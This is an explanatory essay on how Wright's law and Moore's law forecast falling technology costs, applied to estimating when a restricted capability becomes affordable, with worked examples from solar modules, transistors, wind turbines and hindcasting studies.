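# Wright's law and Moore's law as forecasts of when a restricted capability becomes cheap

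## The two laws and the question a restriction raises

Wright's law and Moore's law are empirical rules for how fast the cost of a technology falls. Wright's law relates the fall to the total number of units ever made, while Moore's law, in its general form, relates it to time. Wright's law began as an observation about airplanes in the 1930s, and Moore's law as one about silicon chips in the 1960s. Forecasters now apply both to other products, including solar panels and industrial chemicals.

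Governments and companies sometimes withhold a capability from people they do not trust with it. Often this works only because those people cannot yet afford to build it themselves. If the cost is falling, the two laws can help estimate when they will be able to.

Answering that question requires three quantities. Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of the technology. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses this measure to compare 62 technologies, including beer and computer memory. The threshold cost, C*, is the highest unit cost that the actors targeted by a restriction can afford. The crossing date is the date on which the unit cost first falls to C*. Suppose a laboratory instrument costs $5 million to build, and a government licenses its sale because it fears what small criminal groups would do with one. If no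 such group can raise more than $50,000, then C* is $50,000, and the crossing date is the first day on which someone outside the licensing system could build the instrument for that sum.

All three need care in practice. Nagy and colleagues point out that the nature of a unit can change over time. A transistor in a modern chip, for example, performs quite differently from a separate transistor of the past. For a restriction, the sensible unit is the worrying capability, such as one working instrument of a given precision, rather than a component whose price is easy to look up. The relevant cost is what an outsider would pay, which may be well above what an experienced manufacturer pays. A restriction aimed at several kinds of actor also has several thresholds, because a rich smuggling network reaches its crossing date long before a lone hobbyist does. Lack of skill, scarce materials or the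 risk of arrest may still hold people back after the crossing date, when cost no longer does.

Someone who knows today's cost and the threshold still needs the speed of the fall, and this is what the two laws supply.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft manufacturer, when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had started studying the relation between cost and quantity in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). His main finding was that each time the number of airplanes built doubled, the average labour cost per airplane fell by the same percentage, roughly 20%. Material and overhead costs per airplane also fell as quantity increased. Wright assumed that the manufacturer made no major change to the design.

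Wright had little data. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of bomber production in the Second World War, that one of Wright's series ended before the 150th airplane and another before the 40th. When Wright plotted cost against the sequence number of the airplane, the curve dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, it became a straight line. No theory gave a reason to choose that shape, but it was convenient to compute with and fit later data well.

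Wright argued that costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes disrupted them less often, the time spent setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more airplanes, and better tooling let the factory use less skilled labour. Only some of these are learning in the everyday sense, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Thompson adds that the underlying idea had been part of military procurement for at least a decade before Wright's paper appeared.

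In modern notation, with C for unit cost and Z for cumulative production (all the units ever made up to a given date), Wright's law is

C = C0·(Z/Z0)^(−w)

where C0 and Z0 are the cost and the cumulative production at some starting date, and w is a positive number that measures how strongly cost responds to production. Researchers often call the plotted relation an experience curve. Since few people have a feel for an exponent, they usually quote the learning rate instead, which is the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production and equals 1 − 2^(−w). If w is 0.38, a doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or about 0.77, so the learning rate is about 23%. The same 23% applies between the hundredth unit and the two-hundredth as between the millionth and the two-millionth. Each further cut of that size therefore takes twice as much additional production as the one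 before it, which is why costs can tumble in a young industry and barely move in an old one with an identical learning rate.

Wright's own version differs from this formula in using the average cost of all the airplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, who used aircraft data from the Second World War, applied the rule to the labour in each successive unit. If the average cost of the first N units is a·N^(−w), their total cost is a·N^(1−w), and the cost of the Nth unit alone is close to (1 − w)·a·N^(−w) once N is large. The unit cost is lower than the average cost, but it has the same exponent and therefore the same learning rate.

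At Boeing's main Seattle plant, for example, the five B-17 bombers delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. The standard fit to the plant's records gives a 27.9% fall in labour hours per doubling of cumulative output, although Mishina reports that number mainly to dispute what it means.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer emphasise in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) that Wright's claim applied only to a given model of airplane in a given plant. Others soon applied it more widely. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956), Asher described the curve as a conventional tool for costing aircraft and other military and civilian products, and already asked whether the line on logarithmic paper was really straight. Studies of shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors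 followed, and researchers eventually fitted the same formula to a product's entire world output.

Inside one plant, cumulative production plausibly measures how much practice its workforce has had. A world industry has no single workforce, so there cumulative production is a rough proxy for everything that tends to grow with output, including research, better equipment and larger factories. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, prefer the name "Wright's law" to "learning curve" because it leaves the cause open.

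### Moore's law

The magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of silicon components. His answer was *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965). Its argument was about cost, though people remember it as a prediction about the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the expense of the silicon and its package, so the cost per component falls. Beyond some point, so many of the crowded chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level.

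The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. Moore based that claim on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's article on the prediction, *1965*. He extended the trend to 1975 and predicted 65,000 components. In an interview that Intel published in 2005, Moore said that he had "blindly extrapolated" and that the industry had managed nine of the ten doublings. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, gave the rule its name. In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to a doubling every two years because one of the main sources of progress was running out.

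Moore's law in the general form drops the chip. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe how this came about. Engineers noticed that other computer hardware, such as hard drives, was also improving exponentially, even though the physics of a hard drive has nothing to do with the density of transistors. Other researchers then looked at products unrelated to computing and found the same pattern, usually at a much slower rate. The generalised rule is that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. To keep the two apart, it is simplest to call the statement about chips Moore's original law and to reserve the plain name for the general rule:

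C(t) = C0·exp(−μt)

Here t is the time in years since the starting date, and μ is positive when the cost is falling (Farmer and Lafond use the opposite sign). The yearly percentage fall is 1 − exp(−μ). Moore's 1965 expectation of a tenfold drop in five years corresponds to a μ of 0.46, or about 37% a year. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. But μ need not be positive. The price of coal, after inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. A technology whose cost behaves this way may never have a crossing date.

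### Costs as logarithms

Both laws describe percentage changes, and logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. With natural logarithms the two formulas become

log C = log C0 − μt

log C = log C0 − w·log(Z/Z0)

The logarithm of cost falls in a straight line against time under Moore's law, and against the logarithm of cumulative production under Wright's law, so the slope of the line gives an estimate of μ or w.

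Logarithms also keep the later part of a record visible. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond. On an ordinary scale, the last few decades lie flat along the bottom of the chart, and progress would seem to have stopped. Logarithms make forecast errors easier to compare, too. Forecasts of twice and half the true cost have logarithmic errors of equal size, and an error of a given size is the same proportional miss for a one-dollar module as for a bomber.

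### Whether a restriction can move the date

Time is the only variable in Moore's law. The formula leaves out production, sales and research budgets, so Nagy and colleagues describe progress under the law as "inexorable". If that is right, a restriction can keep the capability from its targets until the crossing date, but it cannot postpone that date. The authorities can only estimate when it will come and use the time they have.

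The formula assumes this, but the history of chips is a reason to be wary. Moore said in the same interview that the industry had turned his rule into a "self-fulfilling" prophecy, with companies writing the expected rate of improvement into their plans because anyone slower would fall behind. A trend that looks regular over time can still depend on decisions to spend money. Elapsed time may also measure something real, however. Mishina mentions research that treats it as an alternative measure of experience, on the view that engineers can improve a product by thinking about it even when the factory isn't running.

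Wright's law contains no dates. What it gives is a quantity, the cumulative production at which unit cost reaches the threshold, and a forecaster has to add a forecast of production to learn when that will be. The usual assumption is exponential growth,

Z(t) = Z0·exp(rt)

where r is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production. As long as production keeps growing at its accustomed pace the two laws usually forecast alike, and Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law the more convenient of the two for business as usual. They see the advantage of Wright's law in forecasting the effect of a policy, on the condition that production actually causes the fall in cost and does not merely accompany it.

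Governments act on the causal reading when they subsidise a young industry. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer summarise the argument, extra production will push the industry down its learning curve until it can compete. By the same reasoning, restricting production would leave the industry with less experience, which would slow the fall in cost and delay the crossing date.

An invented case shows the size of the disagreement. A capability has a w of 0.38 and its cost is now 30% above the threshold, so one more doubling of cumulative production would bring it down to C*. If r is 0.35, the doubling takes two years. A control on manufacturing then cuts r to 0.12. The crossing date is now nearly six years away under Wright's law, but still two years away under Moore's law fitted to the same past costs.

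## Why the two laws usually give the same forecast

In the example of the manufacturing control, the two laws agreed on the crossing date until the control slowed production. That agreement follows from algebra. Take Moore's law, together with the exponential growth in cumulative production that forecasters usually assume when they apply Wright's law:

C = C0·exp(−μt)

Z = Z0·exp(rt)

Solving the second equation for t gives the time it takes to reach any level of cumulative production:

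t = (1/r)·log(Z/Z0)

Putting this in place of t in the first equation gives

C = C0·exp(−(μ/r)·log(Z/Z0)) = C0·(Z/Z0)^(−μ/r)

Time has dropped out. What remains is Wright's law, with the exponent

w = μ/r

Nagy and colleagues credit the observation to Sahal, who made it in 1979, and the relation is now called Sahal's identity. The cumulative production of solar modules, for example, has grown at an r of 0.318, or about 37% a year, so it doubles every 2.2 years. Their cost has fallen at a μ of 0.121, or about 11% a year. Cost therefore falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which is the learning rate.

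Conversely, Wright's law combined with exponential growth in cumulative production gives Moore's law, with μ = w·r. Anyone who expects production to keep growing at its past rate will therefore get the same cost for every future date from either law.

The derivation doesn't explain why the cost falls. Any two quantities that each follow an exponential trend form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, even if they are unrelated. So a steadily growing industry whose costs followed Moore's law for reasons unrelated to production would still show a perfect experience curve.

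### The identity in real records

The identity is exact only when both trends are exact, and real cost and production data are noisy. Lafond and colleagues checked how closely it holds in records of 51 technologies. For each year, they took the change in the logarithm of cost and the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The averages of these two series give μ and r, respectively. Fitting a line through the origin to the cost changes against the production changes gives w as its slope. If the identity holds, the measured w should be close to μ/r.

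| Technology | Years of data | μ | r | μ/r | Measured w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 41 | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

For solar modules, the exponent given by the identity matches the measured one almost perfectly, and for transistors the error is below 1%. For wind turbines, the identity gives an exponent 1.5 times the measured one, which means a learning rate of 7% per doubling of cumulative production instead of 5%.

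Wind fits poorly because its production grew unevenly. The yearly growth of cumulative production averaged 0.357, with a standard deviation of 0.337, so the assumption of constant growth did not hold. A line fitted through the origin gives the most weight to the years of fastest growth. Turbine costs fell less, relative to growth, in those years than in the slower ones, so the measured w came out below μ/r.

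If wind's cumulative production keeps growing at its average rate for ten years, Moore's law predicts that the cost of a turbine will fall to 68% of its starting level, while Wright's law with the measured exponent predicts 78%. The forecasts differ even without a slowdown in production growth.

Wind is one of the exceptions. Nagy and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on their 62 technologies, fitting separate trends to cost and production, and found that the measured exponents clustered tightly around μ/r. This happened because production itself tends to grow exponentially, a regularity they believed nobody had noticed before. Cumulative production roughly followed an exponential in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

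Some of this regularity may come from how researchers assembled the data. The records came largely from published experience curves, and people tend to publish those for products that are growing. Lafond and colleagues also left out electric ranges, whose production showed no growth, because their method could not handle them.

Statistics on a product usually begin years after its production does, so the number of units made earlier is unknown. Lafond and colleagues estimated it by assuming that output had always grown exponentially at the average rate seen in the record. For solar modules the correction is tiny. For milk, whose output grew by only 0.8% a year, it amounts to more than a century of production at the initial rate. Milk has an exponent of 2.59, a learning rate of about 83%, but its cumulative production would take a century to double. (The milk record also tracks a measure of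 performance instead of a cost.) A high learning rate can therefore reflect little more than slow growth in output.

### Why cumulative production looks so smooth

Yearly output jumps as factories open and close and recessions come. These jumps mostly disappear in cumulative production because a single year is a small part of the total, so the two laws usually still give the same forecast.

Suppose output has grown by 10% a year for a long time. Each year's output then adds 10% to the total made before. If one year's output is 50% above trend, it adds 15% instead, and the total ends the year less than 5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

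Lafond and colleagues worked out how much smoothing to expect in general. They treated output as a random walk with a trend: each year its logarithm rises by an average amount g, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ, the volatility of output. After many years, cumulative production grows at about the same average rate as output, so r is close to g. The variance of its yearly logarithmic growth is approximately

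σ²·tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between 0 and 1 when g is positive, so cumulative production is always smoother than output. For small g it is close to g/2, so smoothing is strongest in slow-growing industries, where the latest year's output is the smallest share of the cumulative total.

Over 39 years of data, primary aluminium had a g of 0.088 and a σ of 0.256, so annual output growth typically differed from its average by much more than the average itself. The formula gives a variance of 0.256² × 0.044, or 0.0029, for the growth of cumulative production, which is a standard deviation of about 0.054. The measured standard deviation was 0.040, less than a sixth of the volatility of output growth. Cumulative production therefore followed a nearly smooth exponential curve.

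The formula assumes small, independent shocks and a long history, and it works less well for solar modules, predicting a standard deviation of 0.080 against a measured 0.133. Solar output has grown so fast that the latest year accounts for about 27% of all the modules ever made, compared with about 9% for aluminium, so a good or bad year affects the total more. Lafond and colleagues concede that solar is "not a particularly favourable example" of steady growth, but they found that treating its past growth as constant made little difference to the expected forecast errors, at least over short and medium horizons.

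When cumulative production grows this smoothly, knowing it adds little to a forecast based on the date. For solar modules, the unexplained part of yearly cost changes has a standard deviation of 0.153 under Moore's law and 0.145 under Wright's law. For transistors, the figures are 0.240 and 0.226. For wind turbines, Wright's law does slightly worse, at 0.050 against 0.047 for Moore's law.

If cumulative production grows at a perfectly constant rate r, the two laws become the same equation. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant plus a random shock, and the constant is −w·r in Wright's law and −μ in Moore's law. No record of past costs could then distinguish the two laws. Lafond and colleagues projected solar module costs by assuming that cumulative production would keep growing at its historical rate. The two laws gave yearly declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 in the logarithm of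 cost, so their forecasts differed by less than half a percent after ten years.

### When production growth changes

A single bad year has little effect on cumulative production, but a lasting change in growth has a larger one. Under Wright's law, the logarithm of cost falls each year by the exponent w times the current growth rate of cumulative production. If that growth rate halves, the yearly fall halves too, while the Moore's law forecast does not change.

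The table uses the estimates for solar modules to show the cost after ten years, as a percentage of the starting cost, for several paths that production might take.

| Production over the ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production grows half as fast again | 30% | 16% |
| Cumulative production grows as before | 30% | 30% |
| Cumulative production grows half as fast | 30% | 55% |
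| Yearly output stays at its last level | 30% | 61% |
| Production stops | 30% | 100% |

When annual output is level, cumulative production rises by the same number of units each year, but the percentage increase shrinks, from 27% in the first year to 8% in the tenth. Under Wright's law, an industry therefore has to keep expanding its output to keep its costs falling at a steady rate. Output can stop expanding because the market is saturated, because of a long recession, or because a government has restricted production.

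Growth can also speed up, and Nagy and colleagues used this case to stress that the two laws are not the same. When they wrote, solar production was doubling roughly every three years. If the doubling time had dropped to two years, Wright's law with a 23% learning rate would have predicted that costs would fall by about 12% a year instead of about 8%, while Moore's law would have predicted no change in that rate.

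A forecaster could find out which law holds by watching costs after production departs from its trend, but this would take years. If solar growth halved, the two forecasts would differ by only about 6% after one year, while random shocks move module costs by about 15% in a typical year. The gap grows in proportion to time and the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time, so the gap would become as large as the noise after about six years, and a confident conclusion would take much longer.

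The historical evidence is thin for the same reason. Nagy and colleagues say they can't separate the laws because their database has too few technologies whose production didn't grow exponentially. They suspect that Moore's law forecasts less well over long periods, because the exponential rate of progress in information technology has risen over the decades. That is a reason to doubt that μ stays constant, but it doesn't show that production causes the change.

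### Solar electricity in 2050

Solar power is approaching the point where the choice of law will matter. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) forecasts solar's levelized cost, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction. It splits this cost into components and projects each one. Two components drive the decline. One is the modules, and the other is the rest of the installation, including other equipment, labour and permits. Both have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990.

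If these trends continue, as Moore's law assumes, Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour, in 2020 dollars. The average across the countries in their data was 97 dollars in 2022. They calculated the forecast from experience curves, assuming that solar deployment grows by 30% a year throughout. By Sahal's identity, this is equivalent to extrapolating the trend over time.

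Deployment cannot keep growing at that pace, which would multiply the cumulative total about 2,600 times between 2020 and 2050. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. When it does, Wright's law forecasts a higher cost than Moore's law. The median forecast for 2050 rises to between 12 and 15 dollars under decarbonisation scenarios that Way and colleagues published in 2022. The choice of law has little effect for wind, because much of the cost of a wind farm has not been falling.

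Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference between the two forecasts for solar small compared with the uncertainty in either. They prefer Moore's law in their main text because it is simpler, but they note that Wright's law has become standard in the field and has strong dissenters. They think it is still an open question which method is best.

Their judgment is reasonable for an energy planner, to whom 8 and 15 dollars both mean very cheap electricity, but it is less reassuring for someone who needs a crossing date. On the Moore's law path, solar electricity reaches 15 dollars in about 2045 and 8 dollars in 2050. On the Wright's law path, it still costs 12 to 15 dollars in 2050, and at a 23% learning rate, cumulative production must double another one and a half to two and a half times before the cost falls to 8. If each doubling took a mature solar industry, say, fifteen years, the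 cost would reach 8 dollars between the early 2070s and the late 2080s. That is more than twenty years after the Moore's law date, even though the two cost forecasts for 2050 differ by less than a factor of two.

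## How accurately each law has predicted past costs

Researchers test both laws by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available up to some past date and comparing it with what happened next. For example, one could fit Moore's law to transistor prices up to 1980, extend the line to 1990 and compare it with the actual price. This is a harder test than fitting the whole record, because a flexible formula can match past data closely and still forecast badly.

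In the largest tests, Wright's law and Moore's law have predicted past costs about equally well. This is expected, because cumulative production has usually grown at a steady rate.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues collected every record they could find of a product's yearly cost and production over at least ten consecutive years. The longest covered 39 years. They compared six formulas on these records: Wright's law, a delayed version of Wright's law, Moore's law, and formulas proposed by Goddard, by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, and by William Nordhaus.

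| Formula | What determines the cost |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Time |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Wright's law with a lag | Cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | The current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production, and cumulative production up to the year before |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For each technology, the study treated each year in turn as the present, fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast costs for the later years. It scored each forecast by its logarithmic error, the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast cost. Nordhaus's formula was dropped during the study, and the other five produced 37,745 error values.

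Errors grow with the horizon, the number of years between the date of a forecast and the date it is for. With τ for the horizon, Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the size of the error followed a straight line:

√|error| = a + b·τ

For all five formulas, a lay between 0.16 and 0.19, and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's headline figure of 2.5% a year is b, the yearly growth in the square root of the error, not the percentage by which a forecast misses. Converting the errors back from base-10 logarithms shows that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

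Wright's law predicted costs most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster as the forecast horizon lengthened, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was less accurate over long horizons, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra variable.

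Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the law. Over twenty years, the values of b correspond to typical errors between a factor of 2.7 and 3.5 across the five formulas, and between a factor of about 1.3 and 9 across technologies. Nagy and colleagues put the variation between technologies at roughly ten times the difference between laws. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Someone who wants a crossing date therefore learns more from how erratic the technology's cost has been than from the choice between Wright and Moore.

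Nordhaus's formula, which allows for both production and time, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so far off and so inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. When production grows steadily, the effects of production and time are very hard to separate. Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost falls by 0.12 a year while its cumulative production grows at an r of 0.3. Wright's law with a w of 0.4 fits this perfectly. So does a w of zero with an exogenous trend (a fall that happens over time regardless of production) of 0.12 a year. A w of 1 fits equally well if time by itself *raises* the logarithm of cost by 0.18 a year. Which combination the fitting procedure picks depends on small accidents in the data, and the wrong one can produce absurd forecasts as soon as production growth changes.

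### Forecasting from the latest cost

These forecasts were off by about 10% after one year, partly because a line fitted to the whole record may not pass through the latest cost. Solar electricity cost more in 2009 than its long-run trend implied, so Nagy and colleagues' forecast from that year began with a sharp drop.

Farmer and Lafond instead started each forecast from the latest known cost. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend of −μ a year, so random shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage of materials raises a product's cost by 20%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. These forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

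The random walk also provides a formula for how large the errors should be. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and then extends that average τ years ahead. New shocks will arrive in each of those years. If K is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly shock, then τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ is also imperfect, because past shocks have pushed it up or down. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats the mistake every year for τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is the sum of the two:

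K²τ + K²τ²/m = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks contribute more to forecast error than uncertainty about the true rate does when the forecast horizon, τ, is shorter than the record, m. The two contribute equally when τ = m. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the true rate is the larger source, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

For solar modules, K is about 0.15. The table gives the forecast error at one standard deviation, expressed as a factor above or below the forecast cost, so about two-thirds of actual costs should fall within that range.

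| Horizon | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A forecaster with a short record also estimates K poorly. When errors are measured against the estimated volatility, the expected squared error is larger by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 but only 1.07 when m is 33.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies. They set m at 5, so each forecast used six years of data. Such a short window is poor for forecasting, but it left many later years to test against, and they obtained 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

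This is probably because the shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so the shocks cancel out less than the formula implies. Allowing for this correlation raises the ten-year factor for solar modules, based on 33 yearly changes, from 1.7 to about 2.1. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the observed errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a single value fit all the technologies reasonably well across twenty horizons.

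Longer windows gave better forecasts, at least up to m = 16, beyond which few records were long enough to test. The improvement was about as large as expected if each technology kept the same μ and K throughout. Some records contain clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make old data misleading. At horizons of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though only the longer records could be used to test this.

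Costs that fell faster were also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) was roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ, where μ is the rate at which costs fell. Memory chips had a μ of 0.45 and a K of 0.38, while for neoprene rubber both were about 0.02. So the faster a capability is getting cheaper, the harder its future cost usually is to predict.

### The small advantage of Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues extended this method to Wright's law, using 51 technologies and again six years of data for each forecast. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

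They also derived the conditions under which Wright's law could win by more. If it is correct, the expected squared error of its forecasts is

σ²(τ + (τ²/m)·r_f²/(r_p² + s²))

Here σ is the volatility of the cost changes that production does not explain. The average growth rate of cumulative production is r_p over the years used for fitting and r_f over the years of the forecast, and s is the standard deviation of the past growth rates. When production grows at a constant rate, s is zero and r_f equals r_p, so the fraction is 1 and the formula has the same form as the one for Moore's law. When past growth has fluctuated, s is large and the fraction shrinks, because a forecaster can estimate w more precisely from costs observed during both fast and slow growth.

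In most records the fluctuations are too small to help much. If future growth equals the past average, Lafond and colleagues' figures imply that the second term of the formula shrinks by only 4% for transistors, 15% for solar modules and 47% for wind turbines. Wright's law should therefore gain the most for wind turbines, yet it explains the yearly changes in their costs slightly worse than Moore's law does. The formula assumes that Wright's law is true, and the wind record gives little support for that assumption.

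Because production was mostly this steady, a near tie cannot show which law is right. Lafond and colleagues say they checked only whether the errors were compatible with Wright's law, not whether a spurious experience curve could have produced the same errors.

### Alberth's contrary result

Alberth (2008), in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, found forecasts based on cumulative capacity "vastly superior" to those based on time.

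*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) is an earlier test of experience curves that did not compare them with forecasts based on time. It covered 12 products, including the Ford Model T, nuclear plants and solar modules. For each product, Alberth fitted a curve to the first two data points, forecast later costs, then added another data point and repeated the process. He measured the forecast horizon in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. The procedure gave him up to 130 forecasts for one doubling ahead, which typically took between two and six years.

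The logarithmic errors averaged close to zero. Six doublings ahead, the mean error was only about 5%, while a product with a 20% learning rate would have become nearly three-quarters cheaper. But only four products had records long enough for this comparison, and large errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. For combined-cycle gas turbines, power plants that burn gas and reuse the waste heat, forecasts two doublings ahead were between 18% too low and 10% too high. Those errors are large relative to the fall in the cost of their electricity, which was only about 22% over the 16-year record.

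Several features of the test could have favoured Wright's law. Alberth picked products that were still growing, and nearly all had data for at least three doublings of forecasts. Growth in young industries is often uneven. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of cumulative production for laser diodes averaged 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.63. When growth varies this much, cumulative production provides a good deal of information that the date does not.

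Measuring forecast horizons in doublings of production probably affected the result too. When an industry slows down, its next doubling takes longer, and Moore's law predicts further cost cuts for each extra year. If costs depend on production, those predicted cuts will be too large. With only 12 products, a few slowdowns could have decided the outcome. Lafond and colleagues, who had four times as many products and measured horizons in years, found no gap nearly that large.

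So the result is weak evidence about technologies in general. It is more relevant to restrictions on production, because a restriction that works will cause the kind of slowdown in which the two laws give different forecasts.

Alberth also found that an experience curve's forecasts can be right on average in logarithms and still underestimate the average cost in money. Suppose the actual cost is equally likely to be double the forecast or half of it. The logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is 1.25 times the forecast. Farmer and Lafond avoid the problem by forecasting the median cost, which the actual cost is equally likely to be above or below. The median is usually also the right forecast for a crossing date, because whether the cost has passed a threshold matters more than the average cost.

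### Production that a forecaster would have to guess

All these tests gave Wright's law information that a real forecaster would not have. To test how well the law predicts a product's 1990 cost from data up to 1980, researchers put the actual production from the 1980s into the formula. Lafond and colleagues state this assumption, and Alberth forecast costs at a level of production, with no date attached. Moore's law needs only the date, so the narrow lead of Wright's law overstates how well it would have forecast the cost on a given date.

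A wrong production forecast can make the cost forecast badly wrong, even if Wright's law holds perfectly. Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative production to grow by 50% a year for ten years, but it grows by 30% a year. Cumulative production will end up at about a quarter of the expected level, or two doublings short. At a learning rate of 23%, the cost will be about 70% above the forecast.

Alberth describes a 2004 review by Schaeffer of earlier predictions for solar power, some made by engineers and some from experience curves. Neither kind was very accurate, partly because the forecasters had assumed that recent growth would continue, sometimes at rates as high as 50% a year, and it did not. Schaeffer still judged the experience curves generally more accurate than the engineers' predictions, which had been far too optimistic. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production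 was more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

An authority that licenses every factory and caps total output can put the cap into Wright's law instead of forecasting the market. This works only if the authority knows about nearly all the production that generates experience, including any in other countries or in secret.

Even when production is known, w is uncertain, and Alberth warns that an error of two percentage points in the learning rate can greatly change the point at which a new technology matches the cost of an old one. Such errors also affect the crossing date. If the cost must fall tenfold to reach the threshold, a learning rate of 22% requires about 9.3 more doublings of cumulative production, and a rate of 18% requires 11.6. The lower rate therefore requires five times as much cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every two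 years, that delays the crossing date by nearly five years.

### Technologies missing from the data

Alberth points out that every product in his sample had at least some success. The larger studies also have selection bias. Nagy and colleagues required ten years of continuous data, which excluded any product abandoned sooner. Many of the chemicals in the larger tests came from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which had popularised the experience curve and had reason to choose products that illustrated it. Lafond and colleagues accept that their dataset probably has a strong sample bias.

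Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. The 13 included crude oil, nuclear electricity, Brazilian ethanol and combined-cycle gas turbines. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through one of these records could not have known how the rest of it would turn out. Alberth's 12 products included nuclear plants, Brazilian ethanol and combined-cycle turbines.

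Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis many times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies, but the test can't correct for technologies that were never in the collection.

The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 hindcasts come from the cost histories of only 53 technologies, and many hindcasts cover overlapping years. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating artificial datasets of the same shape, and giving each technology equal weight did not change their main findings. But the evidence still covers only a few dozen industries, mostly in the twentieth century.

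The technologies studied mostly kept getting cheaper, but an untested one may stall, so forecasts based on them are probably too confident, and perhaps too early, for a restricted capability. However, governments seldom restrict things that don't work, and a capability that already works and has buyers has met some of the same conditions as the products in the database. The bias therefore matters most for capabilities that exist only as prototypes.

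### Comparison with expert judgement

The usual alternative to both laws is to ask specialists what they expect. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert estimates with the laws' forecasts for six energy technologies. They gathered cost estimates that experts had given in earlier years, produced forecasts from the same periods with Wright's law and Moore's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The laws' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the laws' ranges contained the actual costs more often.

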